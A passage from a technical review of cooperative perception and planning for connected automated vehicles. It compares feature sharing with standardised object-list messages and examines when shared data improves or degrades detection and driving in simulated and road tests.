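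PEARL is designed for types the ego vehicle has never met. During training, a classifier learns to tell the two cars' features apart while a second set of prompts learns to prevent this. When a new car joins, the ego vehicle runs that car's features through each stored set of these prompts and picks the set whose output is most similar to its own features. The comparison takes 1.67 ms on average, and choosing this way improved AP at IoU 0.7 by 0.082 over a random choice. But the most similar set may still be a poor match, and according to the paper, a bad match can make the result worse than driving alone. PEARL also sends 524,288 numbers per frame, or 2.1 MB at four bytes each, which is about 350 times the 6 kB budget for 20 cars.

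### Retrieving evidence without an adapter

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *INTACT*, avoid training anything for a new partner. The ego vehicle sends up to 512 requests for particular places. Three quarters of them are for places where its network suspects an object, and the rest are for areas where it has little evidence. Collaborators return their features at those points only. For each request, the ego vehicle keeps the response that best matches it and adds the result to its own map through a learned gate $g$:

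$$F^{+} = F + g\odot\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the grid computed from the chosen responses. The ego vehicle's maker trains this mechanism once, with 0.52 million parameters. Collaborators disclose no type code, but every request adds a round trip over the radio, and the version intended for the road needs a further exchange to choose between collaborators.

The accuracy results raise doubts about how much the partners contribute. On OPV2V-H, the AP at IoU 0.7 was 0.801 whether the partner was a second lidar car or either kind of camera car. The reference score without these partners was 0.804. Li and colleagues describe the reference as the ego vehicle alone. If so, sharing added nothing, and the gate may mainly have learned to ignore unfamiliar features. But 0.804 is far above the 0.606 that Lu and colleagues measured for a car with the same lidar and detector type, so the reference may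 instead include sharing between identical cars. In that case, mixing networks barely reduced accuracy. INTACT did improve with more partners on the road data set V2X-Real, where AP at IoU 0.5 rose from 0.678 with one to 0.721 with three.

The table compares the methods on OPV2V-H with all four types of car, except for PEARL, which Maleki and Radha tested with other combinations.

| Method | What the newcomer's maker provides | Training per new type | AP at IoU 0.7 |
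|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | a retrained encoder, kept private | 1.1 to 15 million parameters | 0.845 |
| Faster-HEAL | labelled feature samples and a type code | 113,000 parameters | 0.857 |
| HeteroPROMPT | labelled feature samples | 64,000 parameters | 0.840 |
| PEARL | labelled feature samples, or none if a stored adapter fits | about 4.1 million parameters, or none | 0.728 to 0.865 |
| INTACT | nothing | none | 0.800 |

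Small differences between these scores mean little. HEAL's 0.845 comes from Maleki and Radha, who retrained it with their own settings, while its original score was 0.813. That gap is larger than the differences among HEAL, Faster-HEAL and HeteroPROMPT. On DAIR-V2X, HEAL scored 0.770 at IoU 0.5 in its own paper but 0.373 in the INTACT tests. HeteroPROMPT has not yet been tested on road data.

### What the standard messages contain

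Standards bodies chose object lists. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, defines the collective perception message in *Collective Perception Service* (2023). According to Neumann's *UPER bit incompatibility of different ANS.1 Compilers* (2024), the message has five kinds of container: data about the sending vehicle, data about a sending roadside unit, descriptions of the sensors, the regions they cover, and the perceived objects.

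ETSI's *TR 103 562* (2019), the groundwork for the message, lists the fields for each object:

- an identifier, the sensors that detected it, the time of measurement and how long the sender has tracked it
- distance from the sender, speed and acceleration along each axis, and heading
- length, width and height
- a class, such as vehicle, person or animal, and a confidence value

The message can also describe areas the sender has observed to be free, with a confidence value. Without this, a list with no pedestrian could mean either that the sender saw an empty pavement or that it never had the pavement in view.

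Each detected object takes about 20 values of one or two bytes each, or roughly 35 bytes. A message listing ten objects would be about 550 bytes, including perhaps 200 bytes of data about the sender and its sensors but not the digital signature. If 20 cars each sent ten such messages a second, they would use about 0.9 Mbit/s, less than a tenth of a 10 Mbit/s channel. The most compact feature messages in the V2X-DSC tests were 10 kB, about 18 times the size of this object list.

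The sending rules reduce the load further. *Scalable Cooperative Perception for Connected and Automated Driving* explains that a vehicle decides whether to include an object based on how the object moves. Under the 2019 rules, it reports another car again once that car has moved 4 m or changed speed by 0.5 m/s since the last report, and otherwise once a second. It reports people and animals at least every half second. A car crossing at a steady 14 m/s therefore appears in about every third message, and the receiver uses the reported speed to estimate its position in between. If that car brakes at 6 m/s², its speed changes by 0.5 m/s in under 0.1 s, so the next message normally includes it. A child who starts running just after a report could be 1.5 m from the reported position before the next one.

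The US counterpart is *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), a standard from the engineering body SAE International. It similarly lets vehicles and roadside units describe each detected object by its type, position, speed and heading.

#### Why the standards use objects

ETSI's 2019 report lists drivers, cyclists, pedestrians, traffic control centres and vehicles with no sensors of their own among the receivers. A cyclist's phone can use "car, 30 m to the left, 14 m/s" but has no fusion network to process a feature map. Limited radio capacity was another reason to send little data, and Boban and colleagues describe current work on ranking objects by how useful an update is to receivers. Timing probably mattered too, because F-Cooper appeared in the same year as the ETSI report and there was no established way of sharing features for a committee to adopt.

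Standard messages have compatibility faults as well. Neumann found that different compilers, which turn the message definition into software, produced incompatible bits for the ETSI message. SAE International's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024) had to restore compatibility with its 2020 version. But engineers can find such faults by encoding a known message and comparing the bits. ETSI publishes the message definition under an open-source licence in its *ITS* repository, and its *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024) sets out tests between different makers' equipment. A tester can't check a feature map this way, because the only correct value for a cell is the one a particular decoder expects.

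### What object lists lose

A detector lists only objects whose estimated probability reaches a threshold, so an object list leaves out weaker evidence. Suppose one patch of ground in 100 contains a pedestrian, and two cars looking at the same patch each make an observation that is 30 times as likely if a pedestrian is there as if not. Based on one car's observation, the odds that a pedestrian is there are 30 to 99, a probability of 23%. If the two observations are independent given whether a pedestrian is there, the combined odds are 900 to 99, a probability of 90%. With a reporting threshold of 50%, neither car would list the pedestrian, although their combined evidence is well above the threshold.

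The cars could lower the threshold and send uncertain detections with their confidence values, which the ETSI format allows. But at 23%, each list would contain more than three false candidates for every real one. The calculation also overstates the benefit of both kinds of sharing, because two networks trained on similar data may make the same mistake about the same litter bin.

Features also help when a collaborating car detects an object but locates it imprecisely. In the OPV2V-H tests, adding the object list of the first camera car raised AP from 0.748 to 0.775 at IoU 0.5 but lowered it from 0.606 to 0.599 at IoU 0.7, because the car's boxes were imprecise. HEAL used the same car's features and reached 0.726 at IoU 0.7.

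But many of these comparisons use a weak method for object lists. Lu and colleagues simply pooled the boxes, which lowered AP at IoU 0.5 on DAIR-V2X from 0.392 to 0.376, even with a lidar collaborator. Yu and colleagues, however, had found clear gains from object lists on closely synchronised frames of the same data set. Guo and colleagues found that object lists matched the best feature method on lidar data, at an AP of 0.96.

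A better method would use the accuracy values in the standard messages. If two cars report the same object at $x_1$ and $x_2$ with typical errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the best combined estimate for independent errors is

$$x = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

With errors of 0.2 m and 0.4 m, the more accurate car gets 80% of the weight, and the combined error is 0.18 m. Here too, the errors may not be independent, because ETSI lets a roadside unit merge the messages it receives into a new one. The same detection may then reach the ego vehicle twice and seem more certain than it is.

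The strongest practical argument for object lists is that they are easier to test. A maker can compare its detector's list with the true objects once and publish the error rates, whatever network the receivers run. A feature map can't be scored this way, because how well the receiver detects objects also depends on its own network and on which other vehicles are sending. With 30 networks on the road, there are 4,060 possible groups of three, and each software update creates more. The ego vehicle can also store a received list and trace a false pedestrian to its sender. Being able to trace errors probably matters more to a maker that has to answer for a crash than a few points of AP.

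### Combining the two

Cars could broadcast object lists to everyone and exchange features only with cars that have confirmed they run the same network version. The lists would also serve as a fallback when the channel is full. CoSDH, a 2025 method, already combines features with object lists to limit the loss of accuracy when bandwidth is low. Its messages took 298 ms to arrive in the CooperScene tests.

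Cars can also choose the format separately for each part of the road. HydraCollab, for example, sends a finished detection instead of features for an object that only the collaborator is confident of. Doing this for the pedestrian behind the van should lose little accuracy. The ego vehicle has no sensor data from the hidden area to add to the collaborator's features, and the collaborator's own decoder can interpret them just as well. Features help more where both cars have a partial view, such as when a cyclist is half hidden from each of them. They may also be needed when two collaborators each see part of a hidden area. Neither may be confident enough to send a box, and the ego vehicle could then detect the pedestrian only by merging features from both.

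## Does sharing lead to better driving decisions?

A car that receives features or object lists can detect more road users, but it will miss the pedestrian behind the van only if its planner also slows down for her. Researchers have connected shared data to the planner in three ways:

```
ordinary planner:  own + shared objects → planner → trajectory
trained planner:   own + shared features → jointly trained network → trajectory
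selection:         own sensors → planner → candidate trajectories
                   → check against own + shared objects → trajectory
```

### Better detections for an ordinary planner

In *CooperDrive*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the ordinary-planner design on two Toyota Sienna minivans with lidar, satellite positioning and prototype radios. Each car detects objects, estimates its own pose and broadcasts both. The ego vehicle adds the received objects to its own list, giving less weight to old or uncertain reports, and passes the combined list to a conventional planner.

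For each point $s$ along the route, the planner computes the highest speed it will allow:

$$v_{\max}(s) = \min\left(v_{\text{map}}(s),\; v_{\kappa}(s),\; \sqrt{2\,a_{\max}\,\Delta s}\right).$$

Here $v_{\text{map}}$ is the speed limit on the map, $v_\kappa$ is the limit for the curve, and $\Delta s$ is the distance to the nearest stop line or point where another road user's predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's. Suppose the planner limits braking to $a_{\max}$ = 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle has to start braking 32 m before the crossing point to stop in time. If its own sensors detect the other car only 15 m before that point, it has to brake at 6.4 m/s², which is emergency braking.

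Another object in the list can shorten $\Delta s$ but never lengthen it, so shared data can only lower this speed limit. A false report would make the car slow down unnecessarily.

In the road tests, the minimum time-to-collision rose from 2.05 s to 6.62 s with sharing. This measure is the shortest time to a collision, at any point in a run, if two vehicles continued as predicted. The percentage of planning steps that entered a predicted conflict zone or broke a minimum distance fell from 18% to 2%. The system took 89 ms on average to go from sensing to a finished plan, and it sent 90 kbit/s. At that rate, 20 cars would use 1.8 Mbit/s, which fits in the channels described earlier.

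This is some of the most direct evidence that sharing improves decisions, because real cars were reacting to real messages. But it comes from two cars at a few kinds of junction, and the conflicts were mild. Even without sharing, the deceleration needed to avoid a crash was only 0.31 m/s², about a twentieth of the deceleration in an emergency stop.

### Shared features inside a trained planner

An end-to-end planner is a network, or a chain of networks trained together, that computes a trajectory directly from sensor data. Most are trained to imitate an expert driver's trajectories. To add collaboration, researchers feed shared features into the network, and training determines how those features affect the trajectory.

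In Coopernaut (2022), an early example, cars exchange compact lidar features. *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (2024) introduced CoDriving and V2Xverse, a platform for testing connected cars in the CARLA simulator. CoDriving sends the features that matter most for driving, whereas Where2comm selects cells by how confident the detector is.

UniV2X (2025) trains detection, mapping, prediction and planning as one system, and UniMM-V2X (2026) also merges shared information at the prediction stage. Both send queries, which are vectors that each represent one object or lane, so their messages are smaller than a full feature map. Merging at the prediction stage may not help in general, since Wan, Keen and Vinel found in *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) that it gave worse results than merging detections or tracks in a pipeline of separate modules.

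You, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *V2X-WAM*, added a prediction of what each plan would lead to. A roadside unit compresses its features to 49 kB and sends them twice a second, which takes 0.8 Mbit/s. The ego vehicle multiplies the features in each cell by a reliability weight,

$$R = e^{-|\Delta t|/\tau_c}\, R_{\text{spatial}},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time difference between the ego vehicle's measurement and the roadside unit's, $\tau_c$ sets how quickly trust fades, and a small network computes $R_{\text{spatial}}$, between 0 and 1, by comparing the two feature maps. If $R_{\text{spatial}}$ is 0.8 and $\Delta t$ is half of $\tau_c$, the weight is 0.49.

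The planner then outputs six possible trajectories and picks the one with the highest score. A second network predicts which cells other traffic will occupy if the car follows that trajectory, and the planner uses this prediction to adjust the trajectory.

You et al. tested the system on V2X-Seq-SPD, a dataset of real recordings from a car and roadside sensors. Its planned positions over the next one to three seconds differed from the recorded ones by 0.97 m on average, compared with 1.49 m for UniMM-V2X, the best earlier method. The planned trajectory overlapped with another road user in 0.01% of cases, compared with 0.12%.

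Little of that improvement came from sharing. V2X-WAM already beat UniMM-V2X without any roadside data, with an error of 1.11 m and a collision rate of 0.05%. The collision rates are also based on very few collisions. The rates listed for V2VNet, Coopernaut and UniV2X at each time horizon are all multiples of about 0.147%, or one in 680. This suggests that the test had about 680 plans and that the gap between 0.12% and 0.01% is one or two collisions.

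The reliability weight mattered more than the roadside data itself. With roadside data but no weight, the error was 1.22 m and the collision rate was 0.10%, both worse than for the car on its own.

### Why a small trajectory error can mislead

V2X-WAM's results are open-loop, so the car never followed its own plans. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, tested the same planners in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. They built V2XBench, which has 38 types of scenario in CARLA, and added trucks and vans that block the view and pedestrians who step into the road. They retrained the earlier systems on V2XBench data and compared them with their own planner, AURORA, which aligns roadside queries with the car's own and passes the result to a vision-language model.

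| System | Open-loop trajectory error | Closed-loop driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA without sharing | 1.63 m | 52.1 | 93.8% |
| UniV2X | 2.19 m | 33.8 | 86.8% |
| UniMM-V2X | 1.03 m | 49.3 | 87.3% |
| CoDriving | 1.38 m | 56.8 | 91.2% |
| AURORA | 1.60 m | 76.0 | 98.2% |

UniMM-V2X had the smallest trajectory error, but its driving score was lower than AURORA's even when AURORA used no shared data. With sharing, AURORA had by far the highest driving score, although its trajectory error was 55% larger than UniMM-V2X's. Sharing raised AURORA's driving score by 24 points but reduced its trajectory error by only 3 cm.

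Averaging a planner's error over many ordinary moments can hide large errors in the few that matter. Suppose a test contains 1,000 plans, and in ten of them the expert brakes for a pedestrian. Planner A fails to brake and is off by 5 m in those ten plans, but it is off by only 0.5 m in the rest, so its average error is 0.545 m. Planner B brakes correctly but is off by 0.6 m in every plan. Planner A has the lower average error in the open-loop test, even though it hits the pedestrian in a closed-loop test.

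Small errors can also build up in closed loop, because each plan starts from wherever the last one left the car.

UniMM-V2X's driving score may be low partly because it was developed on recorded data, so Xu and colleagues had to add AURORA's controller, the software that turns a trajectory into steering and braking. But the same pattern appeared when they changed only AURORA. When they trained it without questions and answers about the traffic scene, its trajectory error improved from 1.60 m to 1.54 m, but its driving score fell from 76.0 to 68.0.

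*Defer to Plan* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast on V2Xverse, where V2X-ViT and CoDriving had similar average trajectory errors (0.629 m and 0.619 m) but driving scores of 39.4 and 77.2. Both completed about 92% of their routes, so nearly all of the difference in driving score came from collisions and other infractions.

### Closed-loop results with and without sharing

Sharing has had mixed results in closed-loop tests. *MDrive* (Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 225 closed-loop scenarios built from the US regulator's catalogue of situations that lead to crashes and from real recordings of connected vehicles. Systems with several cooperating cars generally did better than single cars. Sharing improved perception but did not always improve planning. Negotiation between cars improved planning overall but made it worse in complex, dense traffic.

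*CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) lists the published MDrive driving scores for three groups of scenarios. The table includes *CoLMDriver* (2025), in which cars negotiate through a language model. TCP is a 2022 planner that uses only its own car's sensors.

| System | InterDrive (46 scenarios) | Interaction (112) | V2XPnP (67) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, no sharing | 83.6 | 75.8 | 71.0 | 76.8 |
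| CoDriving | 84.0 | 79.1 | 85.0 | 82.7 |
| CoLMDriver | 85.3 | 67.9 | 78.3 | 77.2 |

CoDriving scored 14 points higher than TCP, a single-car planner, in one group and 0.4 points higher in another. On the Interaction scenarios, the negotiating cars scored 8 points lower than TCP. Two other single-car planners, UniAD and VAD, averaged 61.0 and 57.8, so the apparent benefit of sharing depends heavily on which single-car planner is used for comparison.

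Li and colleagues also ran several systems themselves on V2Xverse, using 85 combinations of route and scenario. CoDriving's system scored 55.8 without sharing, 56.7 with raw data, 59.1 with its selected features and 63.2 with object lists. Two established feature-sharing methods, F-Cooper and V2X-ViT, scored 50.8 and 52.0, both worse than no sharing. Object lists did best, which fits the argument in the previous section that features do not always justify the extra resources they require.

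TCP scored 66.7 in the same tests, higher than all of these, and hit pedestrians less often. But it was also the most hesitant system, getting stuck or running out of time on 41 of the 85 runs.

Scores for the same system on V2Xverse vary widely between studies, enough to reverse rankings. Li and colleagues measured 59.1 for CoDriving and 66.7 for TCP, while *Defer to Plan* reports 77.2 for CoDriving and 47.5 for TCP. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, although Li and colleagues ran each system only once.

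### Why a trained planner may not use what it receives

A planner that learns by imitation needs training data that include moments when the expert reacted to something only a collaborator could see. Li and colleagues counted how often this happened on V2Xverse. They recorded the platform's expert driver on 149 usable routes, identified every road user that made it brake, and checked whether each one was visible to the car's own sensors, to the roadside unit, or to neither.

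| What made the expert brake | Events |
|---|---|
| All road users | 7,158 |
| Visible to the ego vehicle when braking began | 6,992 (97.7%) |
| Visible to neither the ego vehicle nor the roadside unit | 60 |
| Visible only to the roadside unit | 106 |
| Of these 106, ahead of the ego vehicle | 36 |
| Of these 36, hidden for more than a single frame | 0 |

In the 36 events ahead of the ego vehicle, it had seen the same road user at least four seconds earlier and lost sight of them for one frame. The longer events were all behind or beside the ego vehicle, such as when another vehicle approached from behind while the ego vehicle was stopped. The data therefore contained no case in which the expert braked for a road user ahead whom only the roadside unit could see.

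In these data, the roadside features almost never changed the correct driving decision. A planner trained on the data could match the expert just as well by ignoring those features, or by continuing at its current speed, which Li and colleagues note is a known shortcut in imitation learning.

This is a good explanation for planners trained on V2Xverse, but Li and colleagues did the count on data they collected with the platform's scripts and did not repeat it on the released training set. The detector can also miss a road user that is visible to the sensors, so there may be more to learn from shared data than the count suggests. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the missing examples don't prove that retraining would fail.

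Other training data could fill the gap. Coopernaut was trained in closed loop on scenarios where the outcome depended on the shared view, with an expert's corrections collected during training. V2XBench has many hidden pedestrians, and AURORA gained 24 points from sharing after training on it. But UniV2X and UniMM-V2X trained on the same data and still scored lower than AURORA did without sharing, so more examples of hidden hazards are probably not enough.

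### Using shared data to choose between plans

CoSel avoids the problem by keeping shared data out of the planner, which uses only the car's own cameras, speed, steering and route. The planner combines possible paths with possible speed profiles and scores the resulting trajectories. If the highest-scoring trajectory would hit a hidden pedestrian, another candidate often follows the same path more slowly.

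Roadside units and other cars send object lists, which a separate network, the predictor, combines with the ego vehicle's own detections. For each road user $i$, it computes a probability $e_i$ that the road user exists and six possible movements over the next four seconds, with a probability $w_{im}$ for each movement $m$. Training doesn't require rare braking events, because every road user's recorded movement is a training example. Li and colleagues also delete some of the ego vehicle's detections during training so that the predictor learns to handle road users that only a collaborator has reported.

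For each candidate trajectory $c$, the software then calculates the probability that the car can keep following it without a collision:

$$P_c = \prod_i \left[(1-e_i) + e_i \sum_m w_{im}\, s_c(i,m)\right],$$

where $s_c(i,m)$ is 1 if the candidate avoids road user $i$ in movement $m$, and 0 if they collide. The car follows the planner's favourite if $P_c$ is at least 0.7. Otherwise it takes the closest candidate that meets this limit, preferring one on the same path.

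Suppose the planner's favourite is to continue at 40 km/h. A roadside unit reports a car in a side street that the ego vehicle can't see, and the predictor gives it an existence probability of 0.9. To keep the example short, it has three possible movements instead of six: it pulls out quickly (0.5), pulls out slowly (0.1) or waits (0.4). At 40 km/h, the ego vehicle would hit it in both cases where it pulls out. The factor for this car is

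$$(1-0.9) + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46.$$

The ego vehicle's own sensors detect an oncoming car. The car certainly exists and has a 10% chance of turning across the ego vehicle's path, which gives a factor of 0.9. Multiplying 0.46 by this factor gives 0.41, so the software rejects its preferred option.

If the ego vehicle slows to 20 km/h, it would hit the hidden car only if that car pulls out slowly. The hidden car's factor becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, and the oncoming car's factor is unchanged, so the product is 0.82. Stopping would be safer still, but slowing down already meets the safety limit and is closer to the planner's preferred plan, so the ego vehicle slows down. Without the roadside message, the formula would not include the hidden car, the preferred plan would score 0.9, and the ego vehicle would continue at 40 km/h.

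Accepting a risk of up to 30% is less dangerous than it sounds, because this is the predicted risk of following the whole trajectory, and the software repeats the check every 0.2 s. The predictor also overestimated risk in validation tests, where a predicted risk of 0.3 corresponded to an actual collision rate of about 0.2. A much stricter limit would make driving difficult, because even the best predicted movement is off by an average of 2 m after four seconds. Near a junction, the possible movements would then cover much of the road.

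The formula treats road users as independent, which can make the car too cautious in heavy traffic. Four road users with a factor of 0.9 each give a product of 0.66, so the software would reject a trajectory even though no single road user is a serious threat.

The rule is stricter for walking pedestrians. In addition to using the predicted movements, the software assumes that a pedestrian certainly exists and will keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. If a candidate would hit the pedestrian on that course, its factor is 0 and the software rejects it, whatever the predictor's confidence. If no candidate reaches 0.7, the car can use one that still leaves room for a safe stop after 0.4 s. If none does, it takes the slowest candidate.

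#### What selection adds

In the V2Xverse tests, CoSel's planner scored 57.6 on its own. Checking its candidates against the ego vehicle's own detections raised this to 62.9, and adding the roadside unit's detections raised it to 70.7. So about 40% of the improvement required no sharing. The gain from the roadside data was 7.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 15.5, so its size is quite uncertain. The number of runs in which the car got stuck or ran out of time fell from 28 to 18.

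The check also works with other planners. CoDriving's driving score rose from 59.1 to 65.6 when Li and colleagues applied the check to it, with 64 speed profiles to choose from.

In 303 episodes, road users that only the roadside unit had reported raised the risk of the preferred option above the limit. In 73% of these episodes, the ego vehicle's own sensors confirmed the conflict within six seconds, typically 1.4 s later. At 50 km/h, the earlier warning gives the vehicle 19 m of extra distance. The other 27% could be conflicts that never developed or false alarms.

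Li and colleagues then staged 72 short scenarios next to a roadside unit. In 40 of them, a pedestrian steps out from behind a kiosk, truck or van. With all sensors working, CoSel had collisions in 17 scenarios and CoDriving in 19, nearly the same number. They then removed all pedestrians from the ego vehicle's camera images and lidar points, so that only the roadside unit could report them.

| System | Collisions, normal sensors | Collisions, pedestrians removed |
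|---|---|---|
| CoSel | 17 of 72 | 19 of 72 |
| CoDriving | 19 of 72 | 32 of 72 |
| CoSel's planner alone | not given | 50 of 72 |

CoDriving hit the pedestrian more often even though it still received roadside features that included her, as one would expect from a planner that has seldom needed such features. The test is somewhat artificial, since no system had trained with pedestrians erased from the sensor data. It also favours CoSel's design, because CoSel's formula uses roadside detections in the same way as the car's own.

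Eleven of the 17 collisions with normal sensors involved pedestrians stepping out, and nine of those pedestrians entered the lane 1.0 to 1.5 s after the ego vehicle could first see them. Stopping from the approach speed of 5 m/s takes 1.1 s, so there was sometimes little time to react. In 14 of the 17 collisions, the software had judged its preferred option too risky at some point in the last three seconds, but the response was too late or too weak.

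When several cars are connected, CoSel also shares their plans. Where two cars' paths cross, every car computes the same order of priority, normally by who will arrive first. The yielding car treats a 6.9 by 4 m box at the crossing point as an obstacle until the other has passed. On the InterDrive scenarios in MDrive, 21 of 175 cars collided with another vehicle without messages from other cars, and 8 did with messages. This benefit comes from both coordination and better perception. Over all MDrive scenarios, the mean driving score rose from 82.2 for the planner alone to 85.8. The planner alone was already about as good as CoDriving with sharing.

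CoSel can also record which road user contributed most to the risk and who reported it, which could later serve as safety evidence. A planner that uses fused features does not produce such a record. In this respect CoSel resembles CooperDrive, which also uses object lists and an explicit rule, but CoSel adds a learned planner to propose the trajectories.

CoSel's results come entirely from simulation under favourable conditions. The V2Xverse roadside unit was always 12 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 7.5 m above the road. Messages arrived instantly and intact, and poses were exact. CooperDrive's tests had real radios and real positioning errors, but used only two cars.

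## Can shared data make a car drive worse than it would alone?

Most of the driving tests described so far gave the ego vehicle exact poses and messages that arrived without delay. Even then, F-Cooper and V2X-ViT scored lower than driving without shared data when Li and colleagues ran them for the CoSel study. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how late messages and wrong poses affect driving. None of the senders in its tests deliberately sent false data.

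### Errors that sharing adds and errors it leaves

Guo and colleagues run detection twice on each scene, with and without the shared data, and compare both results with the objects actually present. This separates errors that sharing introduced from errors the car made alone and sharing failed to correct.

Each family has three types. An object is missed if no reported box overlaps it, and misplaced if a box overlaps it with an IoU of 0.5 or less. A box is invented if it overlaps no real object. The table gives a road example of each.

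| Type | Sharing introduced the error | Sharing failed to correct the error |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The ego vehicle detects a car ahead, but a truck blocks the collaborator's view of it. The merged features yield no box. | A van hides a pedestrian from both vehicles, so she is missing with or without sharing. |
| Misplaced | The ego vehicle has located a cyclist correctly. A collaborator with a heading error pulls her box towards the kerb. | The ego vehicle places a distant truck a metre too far to the left, and the shared data leave it there. |
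| Invented | A late message puts a car where it was a second ago, on road that is now empty. | The ego vehicle mistakes exhaust fumes for a car. The collaborator has a clear view of empty road, but the box remains. |

Only introduced errors make the car's perception worse than it would be alone. They were also less common than uncorrected errors in most of the tests on simulated recordings. With cameras, V2X-ViT had 1.3 introduced errors and 6.0 uncorrected errors per frame. With lidar, the figures were 0.2 and 0.9.

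### The closed-loop test

For the driving test, Guo and colleagues started with V2Xverse's 32 default routes in one simulated town. They kept only the routes that the driving system completed without a violation when it had perfect perception, so they could attribute any remaining failure to perception. The collaborator was always a roadside unit, and a new one appeared every five seconds.

Cars using each sharing method drove the routes with undisturbed data, with messages 500 to 1000 ms late, and with pose errors of up to 0.6 m along each axis and 0.6 degrees in heading. The table gives the driving score and the share of routes with a collision.

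| System | Undisturbed | Late messages | Pose errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 77.1 / 26.3% | 72.9 / 31.6% | 64.2 / 42.1% |
| Object lists | 78.9 / 26.3% | 71.2 / 36.8% | 74.3 / 31.6% |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 / 31.6% | 71.2 / 31.6% | 62.5 / 42.1% |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 / 26.3% | 65.1 / 42.1% | 77.2 / 26.3% |
| Car alone | 69.1 / 36.8% | 69.1 / 36.8% | 69.1 / 36.8% |

With undisturbed data, every kind of sharing beat the car alone, and V2X-ViT did best. When messages arrived late, V2X-ViT had the lowest score and more collisions than the car alone. Pose errors barely affected V2X-ViT, but with them raw data and F-Cooper did worse than the car alone. Only object lists kept a higher driving score than the car alone under both disturbances, and with late messages their collision rate was the same.

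The collision rates are all multiples of 1/19, which suggests that 19 routes remained and that each accounts for 5.3 percentage points. V2X-ViT had collisions on five routes with good data and eight with late data, while the car alone had them on seven. A difference of one route is too small to show that late data make V2X-ViT more dangerous than no sharing. The evidence that disturbances reduce the benefit of sharing is stronger, because in all eight comparisons with undisturbed data, the driving score fell and the collision rate rose or stayed the same.

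Guo and colleagues simulated long delays of 0.5 to 1 s, during which a car at 14 m/s moves 7 to 14 m. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a compact message from one sender arrived sooner than that, though messages from three senders together took about as long. Methods that correct for delay and pose error would probably recover part of the loss. The results also provide little evidence about sharing between two moving cars. In the team's separate detection tests, sharing features or object lists worked better with another car than with a roadside unit, but sharing raw data worked better with the roadside unit.

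### Which errors come before a crash

Guo and colleagues then asked which of the six error types go with violations, meaning a collision, leaving the road or failing to finish the route. They counted each type in the last ten seconds of every run and fitted a logistic regression,

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{6}\beta_k n_k,$$

where $P$ is the probability of a violation and $n_k$ the number of errors of type $k$. One more error of type $k$ multiplies the odds of a violation by $e^{\beta_k}$, called the odds ratio.

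With pose errors, the only type of mistake that had a statistically significant effect was sharing misplacing an object that the car had located correctly alone (odds ratio 1.169). This mistake also had the largest effect with late messages (1.137), where objects that the car missed and sharing failed to add (1.015) and nonexistent objects that sharing failed to remove (1.037) also had an effect. With undisturbed data, only misplaced objects that sharing failed to correct had a significant effect (1.019).

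These small odds ratios matter because the errors add up over many frames. If the probability of a violation is 33% (odds of 1 to 2), one more object misplaced by sharing, at an odds ratio of 1.169, would raise it to 37%, and ten would raise it to 70%. In the V2X-ViT runs with pose errors, runs with a violation had an average of 14.7 such errors, and runs without one had 4.0.

In one of the team's examples, a pedestrian comes out from a hidden spot. With correct poses, the car detects her early and stops. With a pose error, the merged result puts her in the wrong place, and the car doesn't slow down in time. A planner can steer or accelerate past the wrong spot because it treats the misplaced pedestrian as already accounted for.

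The statistical evidence is weaker than the example. Six types under three conditions make 18 tests, and about one would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. Guo and colleagues found five significant results, but none would remain significant if the 5% were divided among the six types. Crowded scenes may also produce more errors and more crashes without the errors causing the crashes.

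The counts also help explain why object lists held up better. In the last ten seconds of runs with late messages that ended in a violation, F-Cooper lost, an average of 17.1 times, an object that the car had detected on its own. Object lists did so 0.1 times, because merging lists seldom deletes a box unless another replaces it. However, sharing lists can add objects that don't exist. In runs with a violation, it added 13.5 of them when the lists were undisturbed and 47.8 when they were late.

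### Bad weather, loose sensors and common blind spots

Honest errors can come from weather as well as from radio and positioning. In *CooTest*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2024) altered real recordings from V2V4Real and measured the loss of accuracy in six sharing systems. Simulated fog, snow and rain each lowered AP by 21% to 22%. Replacing randomly chosen feature values with noise lowered it by 20%, delays of up to 300 ms by 8%, and misalignment of up to 0.2 m and two degrees by 2%. The team applied the same weather to all vehicles, so a car on its own would have lost accuracy too.

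CooTest also counts objects that the ego vehicle detects alone but the merged system misses. Retraining on the altered scenes reduced these from 12,293 to 2,954 for F-Cooper and from 4,115 to 1,598 for V2X-ViT. The smallest reduction, 26%, was for object lists. Guo and colleagues concluded that retraining can't completely repair such errors. CooTest measures only detection, and the closed-loop study of 2025 followed up by testing driving.

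A single degraded collaborator can cancel the benefit of sharing. In *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added artificial faults to the collaborators' camera images and left the ego vehicle's images clean. With AttFuse on the OPV2V dataset, average precision at IoU 0.5 was 0.383 for the car alone and 0.568 with clean collaborators. It fell to 0.373 with heavy fog on the collaborators' cameras and to 0.365 with heavy motion blur, both worse than no sharing.

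Removing the suspicious parts of the message didn't help. Wang and colleagues deleted the cells whose features differed most from normal, and in all 24 comparisons this worked worse than deleting the same number at random. The cells that changed most were not necessarily the ones that harmed detection.

The remedy works on the whole image. Layers in the encoder rescale their inputs using averages stored during training, and fog shifts the true averages. If each collaborator instead uses averages from its own current images, AP under fog rises to 0.520. The remedy fails when image content is missing. With a black rectangle over half of each collaborator's images, the corrected system scored 0.356, again below the car's score alone.

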